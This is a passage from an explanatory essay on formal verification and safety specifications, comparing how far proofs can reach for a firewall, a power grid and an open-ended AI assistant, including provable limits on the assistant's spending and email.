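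Specifications are also easier to audit if there are fewer of them. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, reports that one well-chosen rule about a whole component can replace hundreds about its individual functions. In banking software, for example, a reviewer could check the rule that a transfer never changes the total money in all accounts. AI can help write such rules, but in one experiment Lahiri describes, postconditions written by language models caught only one in eight real bugs in large Java projects.

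ARIA's cybersecurity call requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders, as well as the hired attackers, can look for gaps. This is useful, but all these methods depend on somebody recognising a wrong answer. Anyone can see that 0 is not the largest number in the list. It is much harder to tell whether medical advice is harmful, and no test can determine how large a risk of blackouts a country should accept. Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate about such risks, and considers how to combine their preferences an open research question.

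### A firewall, a power grid and an assistant

How far a proof can reach depends on what the model has to describe.

| | Firewall | Power grid | Open-ended assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must describe | Data packets and the code that filters them | Power lines, generators, weather and total demand | Its users and what they do with its answers |
| What a specification can require | That only permitted traffic gets through | That a blackout is sufficiently unlikely | Limits on particular actions, such as payments |
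| What people can still get wrong | The list of permitted traffic | The size of the largest storm or surge in demand | What counts as harm, and which facts matter |

A firewall, which decides what traffic may enter a computer network, is the easiest of the three to model. An attacker who can only send data has a limited set of moves, and ARIA's call describes this kind of attack surface as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". But that description excludes attacks that trick staff or exploit badly configured systems. If an administrator permits the wrong connection, even a verified firewall will let the attacker in. ARIA estimates that attacks through code alone account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so perfect code would still leave 60% to 70% of that cost.

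For a power grid, engineers know the physics well and can measure most of what matters. They don't have to predict what each household will do, because individual choices largely cancel out. If a million households each have a one in ten chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment, about 100,000 will do so, usually give or take a few hundred. This works only if the households decide independently. At half-time in a televised football final, far more of them will put the kettle on at once. Engineers can allow for this, but a new cause, such as an app that tells every electric car to start charging when the price drops, could push demand above the assumed maximum before anyone has added it to the model. A monitor and spare generating capacity would then have to make up for the error.

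An assistant that answers any question has no such boundary. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on so many facts. Designers could instead forbid advice that the assistant believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

They can still prove things about the software around the assistant, for example that it can't spend more than £50 or send an email without permission. In that respect it resembles the firewall. But the software has to let the assistant's answers through, or the assistant is useless. A farmer who asks about fertiliser can follow its advice and poison the well, even if the assistant never breaks the limits on spending and email.
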